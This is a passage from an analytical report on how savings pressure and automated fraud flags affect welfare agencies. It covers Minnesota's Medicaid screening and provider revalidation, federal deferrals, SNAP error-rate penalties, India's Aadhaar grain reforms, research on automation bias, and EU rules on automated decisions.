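Oz announced the threat to withhold $2 billion a week after the December delay, so the threat does not explain the delay. Connolly attributed the "compressed timeline" to the urgency of the situation. Governor Tim Walz was running for a third term when he announced the review, and the fraud scandal had become the main issue of his campaign. He dropped out on 5 January. Public anger may plausibly have hurried the work, but no published document connects the decision to stop every payment with the election.

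### None of Optum's figures is a fraud rate

The first results could support almost any view of Minnesota's problem, depending on which number someone chose.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 20 | claims rejected in the first round, as Connolly described it in mid-January 2026 | Minnesota Reformer |
| more than 70 | claims denied in the first two-week cycle, as officials described it by early February 2026; none flagged for fraud | Minnesota Reformer |
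| $52.3 million | payments from January 2022 to October 2025 that broke a clearly stated rule | Optum |
| $1.7 billion | payments in the same period that clearer or stricter rules might have stopped or changed | Optum |
| over 90% | autism-service claims that did not clearly match policy | Minnesota Reformer |
| $165 million | fall in payments between the third and fourth quarters of 2025 | Optum |

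By February the state was processing about 100,000 claims every two weeks. If the first cycle was that large, the state denied fewer than one in a thousand of its claims. The denial rate is a very poor measure of fraud, because innocent mistakes can lead to denials and a fraudster who invents a plausible visit can pass every billing test. Optum had also run only 14 of its tests in the December screening. Shireen Gandhi, then the head of DHS, expected to catch more fraud as the system matured.

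The $52.3 million was about 0.6% of the $9.4 billion that Optum reviewed. Those payments broke written rules, but Optum warned that the state might not recover all of the money and that the total did not imply fraud. For example, a driver who uses the wrong billing code by mistake for a real trip breaks a rule but does not commit fraud.

The $1.7 billion, about 19% of the money reviewed, is Optum's estimate of past payments that the state would probably have refused or adjusted if its policies had been better written. Providers who received that money had not necessarily broken any rule in force at the time. Autism services accounted for $1.05 billion of the total.

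That helps explain the 90% figure. If nine in ten claims for a service do not clearly match its policy, the policy may be vague, the test may apply it incorrectly, or providers may not know how to file claims. Connolly himself raised the possibility of bad flags and poor training, and said, "We won't know until we do the work to understand." There was certainly some fraud among autism providers, several of whom face criminal charges. But a flag that marks almost every claim cannot help staff decide which to investigate.

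In September 2026, DHS responded to a summary of Optum's work that Minnesota's Legislative Auditor had written. DHS said many flagged claims had turned out not to be problematic once Optum's tests matched the programmes' policies better, according to CBS News' *Minnesota watchdog urges stronger safeguards against Medicaid fraud*. DHS gave no precision figure in the reported statement, and the auditor had not independently verified Optum's findings.

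The $165 million that Optum describes as "cost avoidance" is a fall in total payments. FOX 9's *DHS Audit* described it as money saved by denying inappropriate claims, but a few dozen denials could not have saved that much. Some fraudsters probably stopped billing once the state began to look. But DHS had also closed one of the 14 services during the year, and it suspended all payments on the second-to-last day of the quarter. If Optum counted payments by the date they went out, some of its savings were bills that the state paid in January.

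### The state removed providers whose papers it had not read

In January 2026 DHS began a separate check called revalidation. Providers had to submit enrolment documents, pass background checks and receive an unannounced visit at each of their locations. The review was manual and did not depend on Optum's automated analysis of their claims. Revalidation would normally take three to five years, according to KAXE's *MN resumes payments to most Medicaid providers cut off in anti-fraud effort* (2026). DHS had until 31 May and borrowed staff from other state agencies.

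By the deadline, 2,061 of the 5,583 providers had passed. DHS sent removal notices to 3,411, or 61%, and dropped the other 111 from the review because they no longer offered high-risk services. According to Power 107's *More than 60% of Minnesota high-risk Medicaid providers fail review*, the official reasons for the notices were incomplete paperwork for 2,491 providers, failed site visits for 916 and failed background checks for 4.

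Those three groups add up to exactly 3,411, which leaves no category for applications still undecided, although there were some. Pine River Group Home had been waiting for a decision since March when DHS terminated it on the day of the deadline. Superior Steps, an autism centre, never had a site visit, and its application was still "pending" when it lost its funding (FOX 9's *Minnesota Medicaid*). DHS had made only 2,300 visits by the end of May, although it pointed out that some providers had not sent the paperwork required before a visit.

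The treatment of Options Inc., which supports nearly 200 people with developmental disabilities, is particularly hard to defend. The organisation told FOX 9 that it began revalidation in May 2025 and heard back in April 2026 (*Minnesota Medicaid revalidation*, 2026). It sent everything required by 20 May, but DHS replied that this had not left enough time to finish the review. Meghann Lewis, a home-care provider, received a letter confirming that she had passed, then another an hour later suspending her funding because she had failed (FOX 9's *Minnesota Medicaid crisis*).

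DHS had sent providers at least three written notices and made more than 6,500 phone calls. It also had good reason to insist on accurate names and licence numbers, because without them it could not confirm that someone caring for a disabled person had passed a background check. Many providers may well have ignored DHS, but that does not justify cutting off those who had replied and were waiting for an answer.

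### DHS explained why it did not ask for more time

In June, responding to the complaint that it should have requested an extension, the department said that the federal government might use a request as a reason not to release the $2 billion, and that this "was a risk we could not take". Few agencies have linked a financial threat to a rushed check so plainly, and the department did so without an inquiry having to question it.

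The reasoning makes financial sense because even a one-in-twenty chance of losing $2 billion a year is an expected loss of $100 million. The department loses far less when it wrongly removes a group home, since the home's owner and residents bear most of the loss. The plan required DHS to finish its decisions by a set date, and a removal notice counted as a decision, just as an approval did. DHS could therefore announce that it had finished on time while thousands of providers still needed a proper review.

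Nobody can know whether CMS would have punished Minnesota for asking. Federal officials had threatened several times to withhold money, so DHS had good reason to fear punishment, but it did not ask. DHS could also have formally finished while letting providers with pending applications keep billing from the start. It did roughly that in June, after legislators from both parties had protested.

DHS had told thousands of businesses that it was removing them, but by 11 June it had restored payments to 2,140 providers that had appealed. This let them bill while the department completed its work, but did not mean they had passed. Matthew Bergeron, who represents residential care providers, thought the appeals were a way for the state "to get more time without drawing the ire of the feds".

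There is less direct evidence of harm to patients here than in the December delay, perhaps because payments resumed so soon. Families described the stress of expecting to lose a service. One owner said she had been paying staff with her own money for two weeks. Lewis's agency reported that the state's system still would not accept its bills even after the agency had been revalidated.

Leaving a fraudulent provider in place also harms patients. Connolly told legislators that when the state recently stopped payments over suspected fraud, the patients affected were largely not getting the services they needed anyway. When a provider bills for care it never gives, a slow investigation leaves the patient without help for longer.

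### Failing revalidation did not prove fraud

By 30 October, 3,896 providers had passed. That was 1,835 more than in June, an increase equal to 54% of the number that had received removal notices. Many of these providers may have passed by sending documents that really had been missing in May, so the 54% is not quite a reversal rate. Another 852 still had appeals open, and 709 had lost their place and could no longer appeal.

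On the same day, federal officials held a news conference in St. Cloud. According to DHS, they said nearly one in three high-risk providers was no longer allowed to provide services, and presented this as evidence of widespread fraud. The proportion is about right, since 30% of the original 5,583 providers had not passed. But half of those providers were still appealing, and some of the others had left voluntarily or stopped offering the services.

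DHS answered that revalidation checks enrolment and does not investigate fraud. Its figures support this. It referred only 59 of the 3,411 providers that received notices (1.7%) to its inspector general, for suspected problems such as hidden owners or listing professionals who did not work there. By contrast, DHS said in October that it had referred 379 providers of high-risk services for possible prosecution that year.

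The 59 referrals do not show that fraud was rare either, because a competent fraudster can fill in a form correctly and be present when an inspector visits. Faye Bernstein, a DHS employee who had raised concerns about fraud in 2019, said that colleagues sent on site visits felt badly trained and worried about mistakes in both directions (CBS News' *Human Services' Medicaid provider revalidation process draws criticism from Minnesota lawmakers*). Some of the 3,896 providers that passed may be dishonest, and a faster review made that more likely too.

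### A sample of 330 claims led to a loss of $112.8 million

The deferrals repeated the problem of unchecked flags, this time with a federal agency acting against a state. *Pauses in Federal Medicaid Funding for Minnesota* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes it as unusual that CMS relied mainly on its own data analysis rather than on evidence of suspected fraud. CMS deferred funding for spending that had risen or varied in ways it found questionable, and for claims from providers it considered high-risk. A federal judge refused to block the first deferral, though he called it "historically unprecedented in its size and timing".

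On 6 November 2026 CMS ruled on $243.8 million of that first deferral, permanently refusing to pay $112.8 million and releasing the other $131.0 million. It extrapolated from a sample of 330 claims, in which it had found 78 (24%) that did not meet its requirements.

Connolly objected that CMS had chosen 330 claims out of more than 6 million, as MPR News' *Trump administration denies Minnesota more than $112M in Medicaid reimbursements* (2026) reports. The size of the sample is not much of an objection. If CMS picked the claims at random, 330 are enough to estimate the share with faults to within about five percentage points, however many millions there are. It matters far more how CMS picked them and how it got from faulty claims to dollars. Applying the failure rate to the whole amount gives

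78 / 330 × $243.8 million ≈ $57.6 million,

which is about half of what CMS refused to pay. The higher figure could be correct if the faulty claims were much larger than average, or if CMS sampled some kinds of claim more heavily and adjusted for it. Minnesota asked for the method on 12 November, along with the fault in each claim and an explanation of how CMS had used artificial intelligence.

The documentation faults were missing signatures and dates, thin visit notes and incomplete treatment plans. CMS has reason to care about these, because officials cannot see home care being given and a signed record may be the only evidence that a carer came. But a missing date does not show that no carer came, so the 24%, like Optum's figures, is not a fraud rate. CMS measured improper payments across Minnesota's whole Medicaid programme at 2.2% in 2025, compared with 6.12% nationally. That measure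 covers a much wider range of care, and it would also miss fraud backed by tidy records.

Minnesota had already paid the providers, so the immediate loss fell on the state. KFF warns that the state could respond by limiting services or by no longer paying some providers, including honest ones. The contested deferrals would total $692.2 million over a full year, about 18% of the federal money Minnesota expected for home care and related services in its 2025 fiscal year.

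CMS has also claimed to have evidence that 870 Minnesota providers are at high risk of fraud or abnormal billing. DHS says that CMS has refused to share its criteria or the underlying information, and has never asked the state to stop paying any of these providers. DHS has itself redacted the weaknesses that Optum found, even for state legislators, because criminals could exploit them. CMS could give the same reason for not publishing its methods, but it is a poor reason for withholding the evidence from DHS's inspector general, who can stop payments to a provider. Minnesota may still be paying providers that CMS flagged correctly, and nobody outside CMS can correct any flags that are wrong.

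## Studies that measure what incentives do to checking and to errors

The agencies in the Netherlands, Michigan, Australia, California, Britain and Minnesota became known because their controls hurt people. An agency with the same savings target that checked its flags properly would not have faced an inquiry, so we cannot tell from these cases how often an incentive leads to failure. Suppose that 100 agencies have a savings target and 20 do not, and that one in twenty fails badly in each group. Five agencies with a target and one without then fail. The target made no difference, but someone who read only the six inquiry reports would probably blame it.

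To find out whether an incentive matters, researchers have to compare agencies or officials who face it with similar ones who don't. American food assistance is useful to study because the federal government has measured the states' mistakes for decades and penalises states that make too many.

### The food assistance error rate leaves out people who were refused

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps low-income households buy groceries. The states decide who qualifies, but until now the federal government has paid the whole cost of the benefits, so states have little financial reason of their own to be careful. To give them one, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) calculates each state's payment error rate.

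State reviewers re-examine a random sample of the households receiving benefits, and federal reviewers check part of that sample again. The rate is

(overpayments + underpayments) / total benefits paid.

Grocery Dive explains that overpayments and underpayments both count toward a state's error rate. If a state overpays one household by $100 and underpays another by $100, it has made $200 of errors, even though it spent the right amount in total. A state therefore cannot lower its rate by underpaying everyone. The Dutch benefits department, by contrast, ignored cases in which its checks led to a higher payment.

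USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in wrong payments. The rate was 10.93% the year before, and USDA (2025) described it as "not a measure of program fraud". It includes honest mistakes, such as a parent forgetting to report extra shifts or a caseworker typing in the wrong rent.

A household that the state wrongly refuses gets no payment, so it appears in neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction. USDA tracks refusals, terminations and suspensions in a separate sample, and reports them as the case and procedural error rate. Britain's DWP samples claims in payment, so its sample misses these cases. But the American rate also counts procedural faults, such as an unclear letter to someone who was ineligible, so it is not the share of refused households that were entitled to benefits. States also don't pay more when this rate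 rises.

A state can therefore lower its payment error rate without making anyone's benefit more accurate. Suppose a state pays $1 billion a year in benefits. It pays $200 million to households with irregular earnings and gets 20% of that wrong, and it pays $800 million to households with steady incomes and gets 5% of that wrong. Each group accounts for $40 million of errors, so the state's error rate is 8%. The state then requires more interviews, and half of the households with irregular earnings miss one and lose their benefits. The remaining households get the same payments as before, but the state now pays $900 million in total, of which $60 million is wrong, so its error rate falls to 6.7%.

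### More frequent reviews reduced errors and participation

SNAP households must recertify from time to time, proving again that they are eligible, usually with documents and an interview. Under pressure over their error rates, many states shortened the time between these reviews for households whose incomes were likely to change. Kabbani and Wilde (2003) studied the results by comparing states that used short recertification periods to different degrees.

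According to a summary by the USDA Economic Research Service, researchers found that short recertification periods reduced error rates, and that states which relied on them more had lower participation. The drop in errors is unsurprising, because a caseworker who sees a family every three months will notice a new job sooner than one who sees it once a year. The lower participation is harder to interpret. More frequent reviews should remove households whose incomes have risen too far. States also chose their own review periods, and a state worried about errors may have discouraged applicants in other ways.

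Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, used San Francisco records to separate eligible households from ineligible ones. The county randomly assigned each household an interview date during the month its certification ended. Everyone had the same deadline at the end of the month, so households with later dates had less time to reschedule a missed interview. If only ineligible households failed to recertify, the date should have made no difference.

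The published version of *Program Recertification Costs* reports that later dates reduced successful recertification by 22%. Most of the households that failed for this reason soon returned to the programme, but a quarter were still without benefits more than a year later. The average loss over the following year was $600.

Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 households in a county would recertify after an early interview. Late interview dates would reduce that number to about 5,460. Of the 1,540 households that dropped out, about 385 would still be without benefits after a year. The county would have learned only that the 1,540 households missed an appointment and ran out of time.

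The San Francisco study has stronger evidence on what happens to eligible people, but it does not test an incentive, because the county did not choose the dates to improve its error rate. Kabbani and Wilde come closer to testing an incentive, but their evidence that eligible people lost out is weaker. Neither study is about officials who skip a check. The states checked households more often, but they also treated a missed interview as a reason to stop payment, much as Michigan treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

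### Some states changed how they reviewed their errors

A state that wants a lower error rate can also influence the people who measure it. In 2017 the US Department of Justice announced that Virginia would pay $7.1 million, Wisconsin nearly $7 million and Alaska about $2.5 million to settle allegations that they had biased their SNAP reviews. According to the federal government, the states had followed a consultant's advice to scrutinize apparent errors more closely than cases that looked correct, looking for reasons to reduce or remove the errors. Low error rates could earn a state a federal bonus, which Congress abolished in 2018.

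The extra scrutiny can only lower the error count, because only cases already marked as errors get a second look. If reviewers find 80 errors in 1,000 cases and a second look removes a quarter of them, the state reports 60. A second look at the other 920 cases would have turned up errors that the first reviewer had missed.

The problem was so widespread that USDA did not publish a national rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66% for 2014 and 6.30% for 2017, after USDA tightened the reviews. Some of that increase may have been a real rise in mistakes, but it is impossible to tell how much from the two rates alone.

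These settlements involve only the few states that were caught, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice was. But they make it harder to interpret any study that measures a state's response to pressure by its reported error rate. When the rate falls, the state may be paying people more accurately, the households that are hardest to pay correctly may no longer be receiving benefits, or the state's reviewers may have become more lenient.

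### From October 2027, states with high error rates will pay part of the benefits

The tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025 will make states with an error rate of 6% or more pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, in most cases from October 2027.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual bill for a state that issues $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | none | none |
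| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

The older penalty still exists but is much smaller. A state whose error rate is unusually high for two years in a row owes a tenth of the errors above 6%. A state that issues $1 billion in benefits with an error rate of 10.62% would owe about $4.6 million under the older penalty and $150 million under the new law. The $150 million would exceed the state's $106 million in errors, some of which would be underpayments.

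The hypothetical state that lost half of its households with irregular earnings would now save $55 million a year. With an error rate of 8%, it would have paid $100 million. At 6.7%, it would pay 5% of $900 million, or $45 million. The households it lost had received $100 million in benefits, most of it correctly.

The bill also jumps at each threshold. For a state that issues $1 billion in benefits, another $1 million of errors could push the rate from 5.9% to 6.0% and cost the state $50 million. Nebraska's rate for 2025 was 5.9%, and Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* highlights that Nebraska was one of only ten states below 6%.

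Chance can decide which side of the line a state lands on. Imagine a sample of 1,000 households with equal benefits, drawn from a state where one payment in ten is wrong by 60%. The true error rate is 6%, and the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.1 × 0.6² − 0.06²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.6 percentage points.

The measured rate would therefore fall between about 4.9% and 7.1% in 95 out of 100 samples. Even if caseworkers were equally careful every time, the state would owe nothing in roughly half of all samples and 5% of its benefits in the other half. The American Public Human Services Association (APHSA, 2026) is right that these rates "can fluctuate significantly", though it represents the state agencies and has an obvious interest in saying so.

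For the first year, states may choose between their 2025 and 2026 error rates, which reduces the effect of one unlucky sample. The law also delays the charge for states with rates above roughly 13.3%. During fiscal 2026, a state just below that level could have delayed the charge by making more errors, though it seems unlikely that any state tried.

Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data that could determine states' share* notes that the June 2026 release was the first since the law created this system. The data do not measure how states responded to the law. The national error rate fell by 0.31 percentage points, but the fiscal year ended less than three months after Trump signed the law, and APHSA says the results mostly reflect how states worked before it. States are now changing their procedures. If participation falls, researchers will also have to separate the effect of those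 changes from that of the law's stricter work requirements, which remove people for other reasons.

### In Jharkhand, a stricter identity check also cost real recipients their food

The best experiment on a fraud control was run in the Indian state of Jharkhand. India sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households through local shops. Some dealers record sales that never happened and sell the grain privately, a loss known as leakage. To stop this, the government required buyers to prove their identity with a fingerprint or similar scan, matched to their national identity number, Aadhaar.

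Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, report an experiment in which 132 blocks, administrative areas smaller than a district, received the new system in random order. The programme served about 15 million people in the study area. The random order let the researchers compare households that had to scan a finger with similar households that did not yet have to.

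The scan by itself did not reduce leakage. Dealers could no longer invent customers, but they could still give real ones less grain than they recorded. The average household received about as much food as before, but households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

In 2017 the government began using data from the scanning machines to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If the records showed that a dealer should still have 300 kilograms in stock, it sent him 300 kilograms less. This greatly reduced leakage, but a dealer who had already sold those 300 kilograms illegally had nothing left for his customers, so many households received less food. Muralidharan and his colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

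The evidence for this later step is slightly weaker than the evidence for the scans. The government introduced the step everywhere at about the same time, so the researchers had no randomly exempted blocks for comparison and had to estimate its effects from changes in deliveries and purchases.

A finance ministry could honestly report the whole reduction in grain deliveries as money saved, because the budget would look the same whether or not all of that grain had been stolen. The researchers estimate that between a fifth and a third of the reduction was food that had been reaching the households the programme was for, and that the rest had been going to thieves.

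The harm also depended on how the government handled the transition. It could have written off the stock that dealers had already sold and started the new accounts from zero. The government would have lost the value of that grain, but dealers would have had less reason to turn customers away.

### Students checked more when they had to answer for accuracy

An official usually has to accept or reject a fraud flag, whatever the agency's budget rewards. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision since the 1990s, mostly in aviation, and they distinguish two errors. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the computer did not report it, and a commission error by following the computer although other information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of both. In a benefits office, an official makes an omission error by paying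 a false claim that the software passed. The official makes a commission error, the kind that produces wrongful fraud determinations, by confirming a flag even though payslips in the claimant's file contradict it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether people make fewer of these errors when they expect to justify their work. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told different groups they would have to explain their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or how well they had tracked a target on the screen. Another group did not have to explain anything.

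Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy, but not when they had to answer for speed or tracking. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, although no money was involved, because people put their effort into whatever they will be asked about. An official whose manager asks only how many reviews he finished is in a similar position to the students who had to answer for their speed.

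But these were students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, ran a similar test with professional pilots who flew highly automated aircraft, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But that result came from a post hoc analysis, and feeling accountable may well not have caused the difference, since a careful pilot is likely both to feel responsible and to check.

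An experiment on hiring with software gives another reason to doubt that a reminder is enough. People checked the software's results more thoroughly if the researchers had told them about its errors, but not if the researchers had told them only that they were responsible for the decision. An agency can easily add "the caseworker remains responsible" to its manual. Finding out how often the flags are wrong and telling the caseworkers takes more work, and California's auditors found that an agency may not know its flags' error rate.

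### Dutch civil servants did not favour the algorithm over a human expert

These findings matter more if officials often defer to computers, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

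| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More deference when the advice fitted an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | no | not tested |
| 2 | 904 | no | yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | no | no |

The result in the third column is consistent and the samples are fairly large, but the experiments could easily miss a difference of 5 percentage points, which would affect 5,000 determinations a year in an agency that issues 100,000. An experiment with about 300 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11 points. With 1,345 people split equally, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points.

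Another limit is that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human expert. They found that people did not trust the algorithm more than the expert, but people might still trust both too much. An official who confirms a fraud flag without opening the file can miss an error that harms the claimant, even if the official would have treated a colleague's tip the same way.

Participants in the second experiment were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Civil servants in the third experiment did not show this difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had become national news, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible,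 but their data can't test it because they had no comparison group of civil servants who had not heard of the scandal.

Interviews also suggest that officials rarely just defer to algorithmic tools. In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow asked front-line public servants how they used these tools. Most said they combined the tool's result with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply went along with it. These are self-reports, however, and few people would tell an interviewer that they confirm results without reading them. Michigan's reversal rates for cases with and without staff involvement cannot establish how common deference is either.

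### The incentive to check may explain why studies disagree

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments in which people received advice from AI. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. These workers earn more by finishing quickly, and many had to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Other experiments tested experts, such as medical students, on a task outside their work.

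The results were quite different when experts did a task from their own jobs. Three of these studies found only weak evidence of automation bias, and the four studies that found none were all of this type. The survey suggests that people in the other experiments may have accepted bad advice because they had no incentive to review it properly.

If that is right, it supports the main argument about benefit agencies. People who gain by finishing quickly and lose nothing by being wrong will tend to accept what the computer recommends, and their bias is partly a sensible response to those incentives. But the studies with real experts differ from the others in at least three ways: the participants knew more, the task was familiar, and they had more reason to care about the answer. We can't tell from this comparison which difference made the experts check. There are also few studies, and the survey's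 subtotals for those that found bias add up to ten instead of nine.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendation. Agreement alone is a poor measure. If the AI is right nine times in ten, a perfectly careful judge will agree with it 90% of the time, and so might a careless one who occasionally doubts it. The experiment also records how accurate the decisions were, which distinguishes the two. For the same reason, an agency can't prove that its fraud flags are good by citing how often its staff agree with them.

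### Time pressure made mistakes worse but not more frequent

A savings target that requires more reviews from the same staff leaves less time for each. The most relevant recent experiment on time pressure comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged tissue samples with and without advice from an AI system, sometimes under a time limit. The researchers expected the time limit to make automation bias more frequent.

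Time pressure had no significant effect on how often the pathologists followed wrong advice. But when they did follow it under time pressure, their answers were further from the truth than the time limit alone would explain. The researchers interpret this as more severe automation bias. They acknowledge that the result on frequency may be partly due to how they simulated the pressure. They used an on-screen countdown, which is quite different from a backlog of 1.7 million claims.

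The AI advice was useful overall. Hurrying made the pathologists do much worse without it, but the decline was less evident when they had it. This makes it harder to argue that a busy agency should withhold automated flags from its staff. A hurried official may make better decisions overall with flags than without them, but still do more damage in the cases where a flag is wrong.

It is uncertain how much of this result carries over to benefit staff, because a pathologist estimates a quantity and can be slightly or badly wrong, while a fraud finding is closer to yes or no. However, an official can also accept a computer's figure for a debt that is wrong by $50 or by $5,000. Ugale argues that agencies should examine how people use such tools in pilots and audits, and doing so with benefit staff would answer the question directly.

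### No one seems to have randomly assigned a savings target to a benefits office

Researchers have tested several of the steps between an incentive and a wrongful determination, but in different places and on different people. The food stamp research links pressure over errors to procedures that fewer households complete. Studies of interview dates in San Francisco and fingerprint scans in Jharkhand provide good causal evidence that such procedures take benefits away from eligible people. In a study of students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that what people are held accountable for can change how carefully they check a computer's result.

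No study described here gave some benefit offices a savings target and others none, then measured how often staff verified a flag before acting on it. The claim that targets cause officials to skip checks therefore rests on testimony and documents from agencies such as the Dutch benefits department and Australia's Human Services, along with an economic model and experiments on people in other jobs. I would not call that weak evidence, but it does not show how large the effect is.

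An experiment would not have to be very large. If 10% of determinations are wrongful in offices without a target and 15% in offices with one, reviewers would need to re-examine about 680 randomly chosen determinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need somewhat more because cases from the same office tend to resemble each other. The sample would have to include people who never appealed, and the reviewers should not know which offices had the target. An agency that plans to introduce a target anyway could do so in random order, as Jharkhand did with its scanners.

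The new SNAP law may provide a rougher test. Chance helps decide whether a state's measured payment error rate is 5.9% or 6.1%, so states just above and just below 6% should be similar in most other ways. Researchers could compare how often each group wrongly refuses people in the following years. There will be few such states, and those just below 6% will also fear crossing it, so the comparison would capture the effect of paying the bill better than the effect of fearing it. It would also depend on the case and procedural error rate, which states have had much less reason to get right.

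## Legal duties and tests meant to secure real checking

Michigan law already required the unemployment agency to appoint people to examine claims when its computer system, MiDAS, began issuing fraud findings on its own. The agency left those people out for almost two years, saving staff time and collecting the penalties. A legal duty to check can therefore fail if the agency still gains by ignoring it. Most rules on automated decisions in Europe, Britain and Australia add a procedure without reducing what agencies gain by skipping it.

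### The EU bans most decisions made by a computer alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right covers decisions made by simple arithmetic as well as by AI. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 bans such decisions in principle, so people do not have to invoke the right themselves.

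A benefits agency can still make such decisions if national law authorises them and protects the people affected. The regulation's preamble lists fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a country may authorise them. A parliament could legalise something like MiDAS, but the law would have to let claimants reach an official, give their side and contest the decision. The agency would also have to use suitable statistical methods and minimise the risk of error. Australia's Human Services would have struggled to meet those last two requirements, since its own analysis had shown that averaging was unreliable.

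In the court case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighted the information behind it, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU ruled instead that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

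California's freeze is similar because the state suspended claims based on a contractor's partly proprietary scores. A European court would probably treat those scores as decisions. It is less clear how a court would treat the Dutch tax administration's model, because the agency produced the score itself and its staff then checked the applications by hand.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding that banks refused almost everyone with a low score. The equivalent for a benefits agency is how often officials confirm a flag. That rate alone cannot show whether officials check the flags, so a court would also need to know what share of the flags are correct, which many agencies have never measured.

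The ruling gives agencies a reason to keep an official involved, but careful checking still costs more. An agency under pressure to save money may therefore hire someone who confirms most automated results with little scrutiny and occasionally disagrees.

### The AI Act covers fraud flags but probably not income averaging

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate someone's eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, which is high-risk even if a case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because the flag itself can lead to delay or suspension.

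An agency cannot avoid these duties by calling its tool fraud detection, because the Act's exception for detecting financial fraud covers only systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

The guidelines exclude tax remission, which is not a benefit as such, and claims that companies make for their costs. Their general principles also start with the condition that the system must be an AI system. Under the Act, such a system infers from its input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. Dividing a year's income by 26 hardly fits that definition. If European agencies used the tools from the earlier cases, the two laws would probably apply as follows:

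| Tool | GDPR ban on automated decisions | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging that produces a debt or fraud finding with no official involved (Robodebt, MiDAS) | applies, unless national law authorises it with safeguards | probably do not apply |
| Risk model trained on past cases, with staff reviewing the flags (Dutch childcare allowance) | applies only if staff draw strongly on the score | apply |
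| Search for departures without a return, with staff opening enquiries (HMRC) | depends on how much staff really decide | probably do not apply |
| Screening of care companies' bills (Minnesota) | mostly does not apply, because it protects people | do not apply |

The AI Act would not cover the arithmetic behind two of the largest sets of wrongful determinations. That is defensible for a law about AI, but an agency could avoid the Act's duties by replacing a risk model with a cruder rule that makes more mistakes.

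The draft guidelines also exempt some tools from the high-risk duties on the assumption that officials will check them. For example, a system that summarises medical reports is exempt because the case handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. But an official under pressure to finish cases quickly may well read only the summary. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year.

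Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, explains that a written procedure telling someone to check the output is not enough, because the system itself must make the check possible. For a benefits tool, this might mean showing the official the payslips and the reason for the flag. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They may not use one that is missing from the EU's database, according to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

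Agencies have some reason to follow the registration rule, because an agency that ignores it can no longer lawfully use its tool. But an agency can register a system, assess it and design a good screen, and still give officials two minutes per case because it has promised the finance ministry a certain amount of money.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that affect access to essential services. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that had not set up supervision in time. It also lets agencies that use a high-risk system process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct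 bias. Previously the Act allowed only the system's provider to do this. An agency that buys a fraud model could therefore test whether it wrongly flags one ethnic group more than another.

### Human oversight can make a bad tool look safe

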